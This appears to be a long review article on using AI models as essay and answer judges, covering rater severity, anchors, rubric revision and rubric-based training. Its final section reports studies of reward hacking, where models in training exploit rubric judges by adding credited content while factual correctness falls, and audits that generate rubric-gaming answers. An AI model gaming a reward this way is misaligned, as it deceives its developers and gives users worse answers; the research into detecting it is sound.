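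The same calculation works for longer scales. If the criterion has levels 0, 1 and 2, with thresholds at −1 and +1, the lenient judge's expected score for this answer is 1.51 and the harsh judge's is 0.92.

Nobody knows these values beforehand, so software estimates them by finding the values that would make the observed scores most likely. If one judge scores low on every criterion, the estimate of that judge's severity rises, while low scores from every judge on one criterion raise the estimate of its difficulty. This only works when the judges score overlapping sets of essays. If one judge scored the first fifty essays and another the last fifty, a difference between their averages could come from the judges or from the essays.

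The scale also has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every answer's quality and to every judge's severity would leave all the predictions unchanged. Sachdeva and Boudol use this freedom to place AI judges on a scale set by human raters. They start with social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness. They fix the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from those people's ratings, and estimate only the thresholds and the severities of nine language models. Each model's severity can then be compared directly with the human raters' severities.

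Users of the Rasch approach also require invariance: a criterion should keep the same difficulty whichever judge applies it. When scores don't fit the model, they look for a fault in the criterion, the scale or the rater before they consider a more flexible model. Sachdeva and Boudol look for such faults by adding a term for each pairing of judge and criterion. Suppose the harsh judge above is an extra 0.9 logits more severe on "uses evidence well" alone. The chance of "met" on that criterion then falls from 0.45 to 0.25. A developer who saw only the judge's overall severity would correct every criterion by the same amount, even though the problem is how this judge reads one of them.

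The differences between the actual scores and the model's predictions, called residuals, can also be informative. If the harsh judge gives a 2 where the expected score was 0.92, the residual is 1.08. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to eight people and to 17 small open-weight language models, all rating the same 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. The two groups' estimates of summary quality had a correlation of 0.37, but the average sizes of their residuals for the same summary and quality had a correlation of only 0.15. The AI judges were especially erratic in rating whether a summary was consistent with its source, while people were more erratic in rating whether it was coherent. So it would be a mistake to have people review an AI judge's scores only in the cases that people find hard.

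### Sunkavalli's audit of 12 judges

Sunkavalli's study, dated August 2026, covers 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination, scored out of 1,000, and 1,400 are English school essays from ASAP, a public collection released for a 2012 competition. The 12 judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta, and Qwen3-32B. One Claude model became unavailable before the English essays were scored, so those had 11 judges.

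Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and decision rules before the main data collection and amended them once, before calculating any of the main statistics. Outsiders can't verify the dates, because the record is in Sunkavalli's own version-control system and a copy was posted on a public research site only after the data had been collected. However, the paper prominently reports that several of the predictions failed, which is somewhat reassuring.

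On the Brazilian essays, the judges' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above it (Llama 3.3 70B). Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between .47 and .56. The table shows six of the judges. Its error column is the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the human score that counts large misses more heavily. The last column, calculated from the others, is the error that would remain if each judge's average offset were zero.

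| Judge | Average offset from human scores | Correlation with human scores | Error | Error without the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | 243 | 153 |

Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation of the 12 judges, so a developer choosing by correlation would pick it, but its scores are much further from the human scores than Nova 2 Lite's. Sonnet 4.6 has the largest error in the study, but nearly all of its disadvantage comes from severity, and it would have the smallest error if that offset were removed. This is the best evidence for treating an AI judge as another rater, because it shows that a judge's severity and its ability to tell essays apart are separate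 properties that need separate remedies.

The offsets from the human average may be unreliable because the Brazilian scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them. If those graders were lenient, every judge would look harsher than it is. The 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on the human average.

The English essays allow a fairer comparison, since two trained raters scored each one. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the AI judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will spread more widely than two raters, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' was still about 8 to 15 times as large. By correlation alone, the best AI judges look only somewhat worse than a trained person. Their correlations with one trained rater were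 .51 to .69, compared with .62 to .77 for the other trained rater.

Severity matters less to someone who only wants to choose between judges. Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for it would change which judges had the best quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Some adjacent judges in the ranking swapped places, but the largest reversal was .029, and chance could produce reversals of up to .107. The test could have detected only large effects, so small ones remain possible.

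### Generalizability theory and repeated scoring

Generalizability theory divides the variance of a set of scores among its sources. If every judge scores every essay several times, a researcher can work out how much of the variance comes from the essays, how much from the judges' general severity, how much from particular judges' reactions to particular essays, and how much from the same judge scoring the same essay differently on another call. Sunkavalli divides the variance for the Brazilian essays as follows.

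| Source of variation | Share of variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | Some essays get higher scores from the whole panel |
| Essay question | 3.5% | Essays on some questions score higher |
| Judge | 16.7% | Some judges are harsher on everything |
| Judge and question together | 1.0% | A judge is harsher on one question |
| Judge and essay together | 14.3% | Judges disagree about a particular essay |
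| Repetition | 7.8% | A judge changes its score on another call |

These shares are specific to this set of essays and this panel of judges. Sunkavalli deliberately sampled essays from across the range of human scores, and half of the judges came from one company.

The division shows how much each remedy could help. If a developer picks one judge at random from the panel and calls it once per essay, Sunkavalli's figures imply that the score will typically differ from the panel's long-run average for that essay by about 98 points. Averaging three calls to the same judge reduces the difference to 92, and no number of calls would bring it below 88, because repetition doesn't change the judge's severity or its disagreements over particular essays. Removing the severity reduces the difference to 75, even with a single call. The panel's average may itself be far from the human scores.

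Repetition can still make a judge look excellent. Sunkavalli measures how far a judge's scores would repeat with a dependability coefficient:

$$\phi(k)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}+\sigma^2_{\text{repetition}}/k}$$

Here *k* is the number of calls averaged, and each *σ*² is a variance from the division above. With the panel's overall figures, dependability is 0.88 for one call and 0.96 for three. Individually, nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two. The formula doesn't include severity, so a judge that took 189 points off every essay would get the same coefficient as one that took off none.

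To assess accuracy, Sunkavalli compared the judges' errors on the English essays with the gap between the two trained raters. On one of the four essay sets, the best judge was slightly closer to the human scores than the raters were to each other, with an error of 2.63 points against a gap of 2.74. On the other three, the raters were clearly closer to each other than the best judge was to the human scores, in one case with a gap of 1.88 points against an error of 3.54. The preregistered prediction that judges would match a second human rater therefore failed.

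Averaging repeated scores is worth paying for if a developer needs to pick the best of several close answers, but it does much less for someone who needs to know whether an essay deserves 600 points. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had language models score four answers to each of 1,753 questions from 1 to 10 and counted how often the best answer alone got the top score. With GPT-5.4, averaging eight calls raised the success rate from 71.7% to 81.5%. The judge only had to rank the answers in this test, so its severity cancelled out. Ties also counted as failures, and averaging cut their share from 20.4% to 4.5%.

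### Showing anchor responses to the judge

Developers can put anchor responses in an AI judge's prompt or use them to calculate a correction to its scores, but they should use each anchor for only one of these purposes. A judge that has seen an anchor's score in its prompt will probably repeat that score, so developers can't use that anchor to measure how harshly the judge scores other responses.

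Rao and Callison-Burch tested the first use on college chemistry, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Teaching assistants had already decided whether student answers to four questions met a total of 27 criteria, each specific to one question. The judge matched 78.0% of 819 held-out decisions without examples and 80.7% with five scored examples in the prompt. The examples balanced met and unmet verdicts so that the judge couldn't simply learn how often "met" was correct.

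That is a net gain of 22 decisions, since 54 improved and 32 got worse. Several decisions belong to the same student answer and so aren't independent, and Rao and Callison-Burch sensibly report the gain for this test only, without claiming that it is statistically significant. In a separate test on chatbot conversations, removing three examples from the prompt lowered exact accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and by 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each configuration only once, so differences this small may be noise. The choice of model mattered far more. With the examples included, the three models' accuracies were 60%, 51% and 19%.

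*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects for physics essays. Five human markers had each scored the scripts out of 100, with an average of 66.3. Five AI judges given the marking guidance averaged 53.6. Yeadon and colleagues then added five scored scripts to the prompt, ranging from near the bottom of the human scores to near the top, and the AI average rose to 64.0. The judges' average errors ranged from 9.6 to 25.1 marks with neither guidance nor examples, and from 3.0 to 5.9 with both.

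This looks like successful rater training, but the judges' ranking of the scripts still had almost no relation to the human ranking. The human markers hardly agreed with one another either, with an average rank correlation of 0.05, so there was little agreement for the judges to match. Judging by the spread of the human marks, a marker who gave every script the human average would be off by only about 2 marks, less than any of the judges. The examples evidently taught the judges what marks people usually give, but this test can't show whether the judges also learned to recognise a good essay.

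Lail and Markham's results suggest something similar. Adding one scored reference answer raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points when they called the judge once, and by almost nothing when they averaged the scores from eight calls. A reference from a different category of question worked as well as one from the same category. The language model itself produced the reference scores, so the example could make the judge use the scale more consistently but couldn't bring in a human standard.

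Researchers disagree about which anchors to show. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *DA-RAC*, retrieve scored examples similar to the answer being graded, weight them by similarity, and report better results than with a fixed set. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed text worked better than examples chosen for similarity. Its judge estimated a score for each example and then was shown the correct one, and the similar examples pulled later scores towards whichever texts had come last. The difference may lie in the weighting or in how the examples were presented to the judge. ETS's advice to cover every score level fits the Austrian result, but both kinds of anchor are worth testing on held-out answers before choosing one.

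In another part of their study, Yeadon and colleagues gave judges deliberately false solutions to physics questions, and the average error of the judges' combined marks rose from 13% of the available marks with no solution to 32% with a false one. The experiment used model solutions rather than scored student answers, but it is still a good reason for experts to verify anchor scores before a judge sees them, as examination programmes already do for human raters.

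### Using anchors to adjust the scores

The simplest adjustment subtracts the judge's average score from the human average on a sample of essays, then adds the difference to every later score. Sunkavalli tried this on the Brazilian essays after finishing the preregistered work, repeatedly drawing random essays as anchors and testing the correction on 400 others.

The average error across the 12 judges fell from 191 points to 167 with ten anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first ten. An adjustment that also stretched or compressed each judge's scale reduced the error to 154. A more flexible method, which matches the whole distribution of the judge's scores to the human one, did worse, at 178, because 100 essays were too few to estimate it well.

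The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the human average would produce an error of about 180. The uncorrected judges typically had larger errors than that, while the corrected judges had slightly smaller ones.

Sunkavalli also tested a pass mark of 600 with Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges. Before the correction, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on the judge's. With 100 anchors, that share fell to 10%. But the correction added about 150 points to every score, so the share that failed on the human scores but passed on the judge's rose from 1% to 16%. The two still disagreed on 26% of essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, which seems right even if some of the errors are in the human scores.

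A constant correction also assumes that a judge is equally harsh on good and bad essays. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that were scored generously by chance, and any second scorer would tend to score those lower. Sunkavalli checked for this with the English essays by sorting them by one trained rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but not on the third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth. A developer who plans to add a constant should therefore first check, with separate anchors, whether it fits both weak and strong answers.

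More elaborate adjustments can change the ranking of answers as well as their average score. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, asked a language model nine questions about each conversation between a user and a technical-support chatbot, then trained a small neural network to predict each human annotator's ratings from the model's answers. For overall satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 4, the error was below 0.5, about half that of the unadjusted model. The judge was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but the approach doesn't depend on it. Much like the Rasch model, the approach treats human annotators as individuals with their own habits, but it requires several hundred annotated conversations. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) also aligns the judge's scores with the human scale in a separate step, and performance dropped when that step was left out.

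It isn't clear whether showing an AI judge human-rated examples or adjusting its scores works better in general. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared the two for one fine-tuned model that scored health advice in Indian languages. Adding human-rated examples to the prompt raised the model's correlation with human scores to .18. Rescaling its scores on human anchors never did as well, and had no reliable benefit with fewer than about 40 anchors. But a correlation of .18 is too low for most purposes, and they tried the examples in this form with only one family of models.

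### Do AI judges meet the assumptions?

One objection to this view is that the statistical models were built for raters who are stable and work independently, and that AI judges do not meet either condition. This is partly correct, and how much it matters depends on what a developer wants to conclude from the scores.

The Rasch model assumes that, once quality, difficulty, severity and thresholds are accounted for, one score doesn't help predict another. Sunkavalli's judges scored all five criteria in a single reply, so their scores were unlikely to be independent in this way. Infit, a statistic that compares the size of the residuals with what the model predicts, should be close to 1. For these judges it ranged from .11 to .78, which means that their scores were far more predictable than independent scores would be. Treating them as independent would make the estimates look more precise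 than they are. Sunkavalli therefore used the model only as a description, and confirmed that the raw averages put the judges in the same order of severity.

A developer can prevent some of this dependence by scoring each criterion in a separate call and keeping earlier scores out of the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests the effect of presenting a random number in the prompt as a previous judge's score for an answer, and concludes that such scores compromise the independence of the next score. Examination programmes hide one rater's score from the next for the same reason.

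Dependence between different judges is harder to remove. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with two classifiers that return probabilities and write no text. In the cases where a classifier was most confident but wrong according to the human labels, the language models repeated one classifier's wrong answer 96% of the time and the other's 86.5% of the time. Independent errors would have coincided about half the time. Some of the human labels may be wrong or may follow conventions missing from the rubric, but either way a second AI judge is a poor check on the first.

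The same problem limits the benefit of averaging a panel. Mukherjee and colleagues compared AI judges and a third human with the average of two human raters. They report angles, which I have converted roughly to correlations. For linguistic acceptability, the third human correlated with that average at .43, a single AI judge at .25 and five judges together at .38. They estimate that no number of such judges would reach the human figure. On a rubric with checkable requirements, two AI judges together reached .57 and the human .55. A panel can therefore replace a second rater well when the criterion is easy to verify, but it can mislead when the criterion calls for taste.

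An AI judge's severity may also be unstable. Sunkavalli found that new versions of a model could be much harsher or more lenient than the old ones, and that rewording the English rubric changed the judges' order of severity. In Sachdeva and Boudol's data, 30 of the 90 pairings of judge and question needed their own severity correction. Human raters have this fault too, and Eckes lists it among the standard rater effects. Supporters of the rater view can reasonably reply that they found these failures by using rater models. But each correction must be estimated from human-scored answers. A judge with one steady offset needs perhaps 10 to 30 of these anchors. If its severity depends on the criterion, the quality of the answer and the version of the model, it will need that many for each combination, and much of the saving from using an AI judge disappears.

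Some of these methods require stronger assumptions than others. Measuring a judge's average offset on anchors requires that later answers resemble the anchors and that the judge stays the same, but not that judges are independent or that a judge is equally severe on every essay. Treating agreement among several AI judges as evidence that they are right requires their errors to be independent, and there is strong evidence that they aren't.

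All of these measurements will soon be out of date. Sunkavalli's newest judges were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Rao and Callison-Burch ran their chemistry test on models they accessed in February and March 2026, and stronger models have since replaced nearly all of them. A developer shouldn't apply any of the offsets to a current model. The shared errors may last longer, because the comparison with classifiers used language models from September 2026, and each company's more expensive model repeated the errors.

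## The case for rewriting the rubric to suit the AI judge

A human rater who scores "uses evidence well" remembers studying anchor responses, arguing with colleagues over practice essays, and hearing the trainer explain the difficult ones. The rubric can be brief because this training fills in what it leaves out. An AI judge gets no such preparation. On each call, it has only the prompt and what it learned when its developer trained it. Some researchers conclude that developers should keep revising the rubric's wording until that particular judge scores well, even if a human examiner would find the result odd.

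Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, argue for rewriting the rubric to suit the AI judge in essay scoring. In their method, the judge does something in writing that is like what human raters do when they discuss practice essays.

### A judge that revises its own rubric

Each round of the method has three steps:

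1. The judge scores ten essays from a training set with the current rubric and gives a reason for each score.
2. The same model then receives the rubric, the essays, its own scores and reasons, and the human scores. The prompt asks it to look for patterns in its right and wrong scores and to write a better rubric.
3. The judge scores a separate validation set with the new rubric. If quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with the human scores beats the best result so far, the new rubric replaces the old one. Otherwise the program discards it.

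Harada and colleagues ran ten rounds with 100 training essays and 100 validation essays, then measured QWK on essays that had played no part in the revision. These were 179 essays on one ASAP question and 1,100 from TOEFL11, a collection of essays by learners of English. They started from the official scoring guide, from a simplified version of it, and from a single sentence asking for a score based on the response's content. All the runs for one open-weight model cost about $25. Their main comparison gives these QWK values:

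| Starting rubric | ASAP, before | ASAP, after | TOEFL11, before | TOEFL11, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official guide | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified guide | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One sentence | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

On ASAP, the official guide evidently suited the judge poorly, and a one-sentence rubric did slightly better after revision. On TOEFL11, the single sentence was already almost as good as the official guide, so a rewrite had less to recover. The fall from 0.58 to 0.56 is small enough to be chance. Four of the five models tested did better with a revised rubric than with the official one on ASAP, but only two did on TOEFL11. TOEFL11 has only three score levels, which gives the judge fewer errors to learn from, though Harada and colleagues leave open whether that explains the difference.

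The revised rubrics put key evidence in bold, add a summary table at the end, and state many conditional rules of the form "if the essay does this, give it that score". These rules may help the judge distinguish a 3 from a 4, or they may only raise the scores of a judge that grades too harshly. Either change can increase QWK. If human scores are spread evenly from 3 to 6, a rewrite that moves the judge from two points too low to one point too low raises QWK from 0.38 to 0.71, and adding one point to every score would do the same. Harada and colleagues optimise and report only QWK, so their results can't separate the two effects.

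The loop also treats the human scores as correct and, unlike an examination programme, has no step for rechecking them. If a tired rater gave a good essay a 2, the model has to search for a rule that would justify that score.

### Keeping the criteria and changing the procedure around them

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* separates the judge's reading of the criteria from its use of the scale. A language model first converts the human rubric into a single checklist for every essay. For each item, the judge decides whether the quality is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence that a program checks against the essay where it can. Human scores are used only at the end, when a statistical model fitted to 200 scored examples converts the checklist results to the human scale.

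With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this raised QWK from 0.46 to 0.71 on ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of essays scored from 1 to 6. The researchers also applied the same final conversion to the scores the judge gave when it simply read the rubric, which raised their QWK to 0.54. So correcting the scale accounts for about a third of the improvement on these essays, and somewhat over half on two of the other three collections. Some of the gain in Harada and colleagues' experiment may well come from correcting the scale too.

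It is less clear which other parts of the procedure matter. Leaving out the fixed checklist or the cited evidence lowered QWK on ASAP 2.0 by 0.02 to 0.03, less than the standard errors of those results. The full procedure still performed well when the researchers reworded the rubric or reversed the order of its criteria.

This approach keeps any flaws in the original rubric. If vacuous writing can earn top marks under the rubric, it can under the checklist too. A rewriting loop could do better, because human raters may have marked vacuous essays down despite the rubric, and the model could use their scores to add the missing criterion. But if raters favour long essays, it could just as easily add a rule about length. Both rules would raise agreement with the human scores, so someone who knows what the examination should measure has to read the revised rubric and decide which rules to keep.

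### Splitting criteria that too many answers meet

Often there is no official rubric to revise. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a separate set of criteria for each open-ended question, which a judge uses to choose the better of two answers.

The model first reads eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and drafts criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For a question about a failed pump, "explains the cause" might become "identifies the worn valve" and "explains why the valve wore out". The method then discards any criterion that favours answers from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over those from GPT-4o, and any that largely repeats an existing one. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. The average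 number of criteria grows from 7.4 to about 20.

Twenty criteria that overlap are worth much less than twenty independent ones. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on the probability that the weighted criteria pick the wrong answer:

$$P(\text{error})\le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w}\right)$$

Here *w* holds the weights, *μ* measures how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better answer, and *Σ* describes how large the criteria's errors are and how far they go together. If *m* criteria are equally good and equally weighted, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, it follows that they are worth only

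$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent criteria. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty criteria are worth 1.9, and no number of them would be worth more than two. The final step therefore estimates the correlations from answers without human labels and sets the weights so that a cluster of similar criteria can't dominate the total.

They tested the method on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on PPE, a larger set of human preferences. When GPT-4o both wrote the criteria and judged, the percentages of correct choices were as follows.

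| Criteria given to the judge | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Drafted without seeing any answers | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Drafted after reading sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Criteria that the model wrote without seeing any answers made the judge worse than a coin toss on JudgeBench. Most of the improvement there came from letting the model read sample answers first, as rubric writers do when they pilot a rubric for human graders. On PPE, however, the judge still did worse with criteria written this way than with none, and it improved only after the splitting and filtering.

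The method's score depends heavily on which models write the sample answers. Its best version scored 73.3% on JudgeBench, but only 62.3% when all the sample answers came from GPT-4o and 60.3% when a weak model's answers replaced Gemini's. The 60.3% result is probably because it takes several strong answers to show that a criterion is too broad.

The filter that compares a weak model with a strong one is a crude substitute for human judgment. If GPT-4o writes longer answers, the filter could throw out a good criterion about brevity. The method also favours criteria that separate the sample answers, which suits a judge choosing between two answers but not one checking a minimum standard. "Does not recommend a dangerous dose" is an essential criterion for medical advice even if all eight answers meet it.

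### Selecting the most useful criteria from a large pool

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, start with too many criteria and choose among them. They have several AI judges apply every criterion to answers from several AI systems, then ask whether the judges can apply the criterion consistently. If all the judges agree on *a* of *n* answers, its measurability is

$$\frac{a+1}{n+2}$$

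In the strictest setting, a criterion needs a score of at least 0.80 to stay. With 15 answers, the judges must be unanimous on at least 13, which gives 0.82, because 12 gives only 0.76. The method needs at least three judges.

A criterion that judges apply consistently may still be useless, for example because every system meets it. The second step uses item response theory, the family of models to which the Rasch model belongs. For a system of quality *θ*, the probability of meeting a criterion and the information the criterion provides are

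$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},\qquad I=a^2P(1-P)$$

where *b* is now the difficulty of the criterion and *a* (a different quantity from the count above) is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of meeting it rises with quality. If *a* is 1, a criterion that such a system has an even chance of meeting provides information of 0.25, and one that it meets 95% of the time provides 0.05. The method adds criteria one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds most to what the earlier choices already provide. Once it has several that separate average systems, it starts to prefer one that separates the best.

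On financial questions that call for a recommendation, 49 criteria chosen this way reproduced the ranking of systems as well as 131 chosen at random. That would save a lot of judging, but the ranking came from other criteria in the same pool, not from experts.

JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, does have human labels, and there the measurability filter raised kappa between the AI judges and the humans from 0.604 to 0.743. Part of that rise is automatic, because the filter removes criteria on which the judges disagree, much as merging two score levels removes disagreements over which of the two to give. On these tasks, a criterion's measurability correlated at only 0.13 with the judges' agreement with humans on it. AI judges often make the same mistakes, so the filter can keep a criterion that all of them misread. Chen and colleagues report that their judges were more lenient than the humans,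 and that the method can't supply a quality missing from the pool.

### New answers and new judges

A rubric fitted to 100 essays may contain rules that work only for those essays. Harada and colleagues' loop chooses among up to ten new rubrics by scoring the same 100 validation essays each time. Suppose ten rubrics are equally good and chance moves each one's validation QWK by about 0.05. The highest-scoring one will look about 0.08 better than it is. Harada and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the final result on separate essays, but a developer who reported the validation figure would overstate the gain.

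*RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each edit on answers that the loop has never used before. In each round, a language model proposes five edits, and a predictive model trained on the results of earlier edits picks at most one of them. The judge tries out only that edit, and the loop accepts it only if it passes the test. The test counts the errors the edit corrects separately from the errors it introduces. For example, stricter requirements for a 4 may correct the scores of thirty essays that didn't deserve a 4 and wrongly demote twenty that did, and a small rise in overall accuracy would hide those new errors. An edit's effect also depends on earlier edits. In one example from the paper, an edit corrected 41 scores and spoiled 10 when it followed one revision, but corrected 7 and spoiled 23 when it followed another. So developers can't collect edits that worked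 elsewhere and assume they will work together.

Using fresh answers for every test is expensive because each test needs many of them. To show with 95% confidence that an edit makes no more than 8% of previously correct decisions wrong, it must be tested on at least 36 such decisions without making any of them wrong. There may never be that many for a rare score, such as a 6.

With gpt-5-mini as the judge, Pu and colleagues' method raised exact agreement with human scores on ASAP 2.0 from 18% to 47%, while three earlier optimisers reached 21% to 24%. I am cautious about the size of this gain because the judge started barely above the 17% or so expected from guessing among six levels. Its QWK with the original rubric was 0.14, whereas the older GPT-4o-mini reached 0.46 on the same collection in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. On a set of short answers scored on four levels, the smallest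 judge matched the human score 2% of the time. A judge that does so much worse than guessing probably has trouble with the scale or the reply format, which almost any sensible revision might fix.

As stated, the acceptance rule requires confidence that an edit corrects at least 80% of the errors it targets. But the edits the method selected corrected only 16% on average, so it is unclear how more than a few could have passed.

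There is much less evidence on whether a rubric fitted to one judge works for another. Harada and colleagues revised a separate rubric for each model, and Shen and colleagues' judges generated the criteria they used. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *PReMISE*. They extracted general criteria from human preferences between pairs of answers, kept those that pointed towards the preferred answer, and gave the same criteria to three judges. The criteria worked well for the two larger judges, but the smallest, Qwen3-32B, chose more accurately without a rubric.

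A developer who switches judges should therefore retest the rubric. Keeping one judge out of the revision process would also help. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes this precaution when an AI agent writes benchmarks. It tries the tasks on models whose results the agent never sees, in case the tasks are hard only for the models whose results it has seen.

*Rubricon* (2026) measures its revised rubrics against rubrics that experts wrote, so it isn't fitting them to the habits of particular raters. Two rounds of revision raised the average match by 17.6%, from about 0.36 to about 0.43, which still leaves a large gap between the revised rubrics and the experts' rubrics.

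### When a rubric becomes a training reward

None of these held-out tests includes answers written to score well on the revised rubric. The held-out essays come from the same students as the training essays, and those students had never seen that rubric. Once people or models start writing to satisfy the rubric, their answers change, and a rule that used to separate good essays from bad ones may stop working.

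Roy and colleagues audited rubrics for this weakness. One language model wrote answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. Another, which couldn't see the scores, checked whether the high-scoring answers did violate that purpose. With their own criteria, 46.4% of the attempts earned an undeserved high score. They then revised the criteria, for example by stating when a criterion applies or capping the score of certain answers. The rate fell to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges. These rates are approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations the checking model reported.

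Their criteria were at first easier to exploit than some vaguer ones, apparently because specific wording gives a clearer target. High agreement between judges did not mean that a rubric was hard to exploit. Among the six sources of rubrics they compared, the source with the lowest agreement also had the lowest rate of undeserved high scores, at 30%. The source with the highest rate, 52%, had some of the best agreement.

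In reinforcement learning with rubrics, a model in training writes several answers to a question, a judge decides which criteria each answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Training then makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. They used either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) for the rewards, and checked the results with three leading models.

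With the weak judge, the reward kept rising, but the improvement measured by the three checking models was much smaller and soon levelled off. Early in the medical training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. Typically the judge had accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. With the strong judge, the rejected share on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21%.

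But a more accurate judge didn't solve the whole problem. The three checking models compared the original model's answers with its answers after medical training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

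The wording of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. About 90% of their total weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to criteria about being correct or leaving things out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. The judges without rubrics were also AI models, and doctors might have minded the extra length less. Still, the drop in factual correctness is hard to attribute to taste.

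Shen and colleagues report more encouraging results from training with their split and filtered criteria. Qwen3-4B improved on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations. Its accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points, but instruction following and completeness rose more, by 16.0 and 12.5 points. HealthBench-Hard itself uses rubrics to score answers, and by Mahmoud and colleagues' count, about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench rewards the presence of content. Such a test could easily miss the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found, so Shen and colleagues' models also need a comparison without rubrics.

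Adding up criteria also lets an answer miss a critical one and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 1 point for each of ten background facts. An answer with all ten facts but no such advice gets 10 out of 15, while an answer with the advice and four facts gets 9. Making the advice worth 7 points would put the second answer ahead in this case, but requiring the advice for any high score is safer.

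Researchers have proposed several other remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score on unfamiliar questions. It also randomly omits some criteria at each training step so that the model can't learn to satisfy one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training. Neither approach removes the need to look at the answers without the rubric.

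Teachers face a similar problem when they coach students for an examination. If they say that a top score requires an explanation after the evidence, students may learn to reason about evidence, as the examiners want, or they may learn to write "this shows that my opponent is wrong" after every quotation. Teachers can't tell which has happened from the rubric alone, but they might find out by setting an unfamiliar task with a differently worded rubric.

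The pressure on a model in training is much greater than on a student. A student may get a few dozen essays back in a year and has reasons to write well besides the score. The medical training in Mahmoud and colleagues' study went through 12,519 questions five times, with a reward for every answer. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. An examination programme can look for coached answers and revise its rubric between administrations, but a developer may have to do so several times in one training run.

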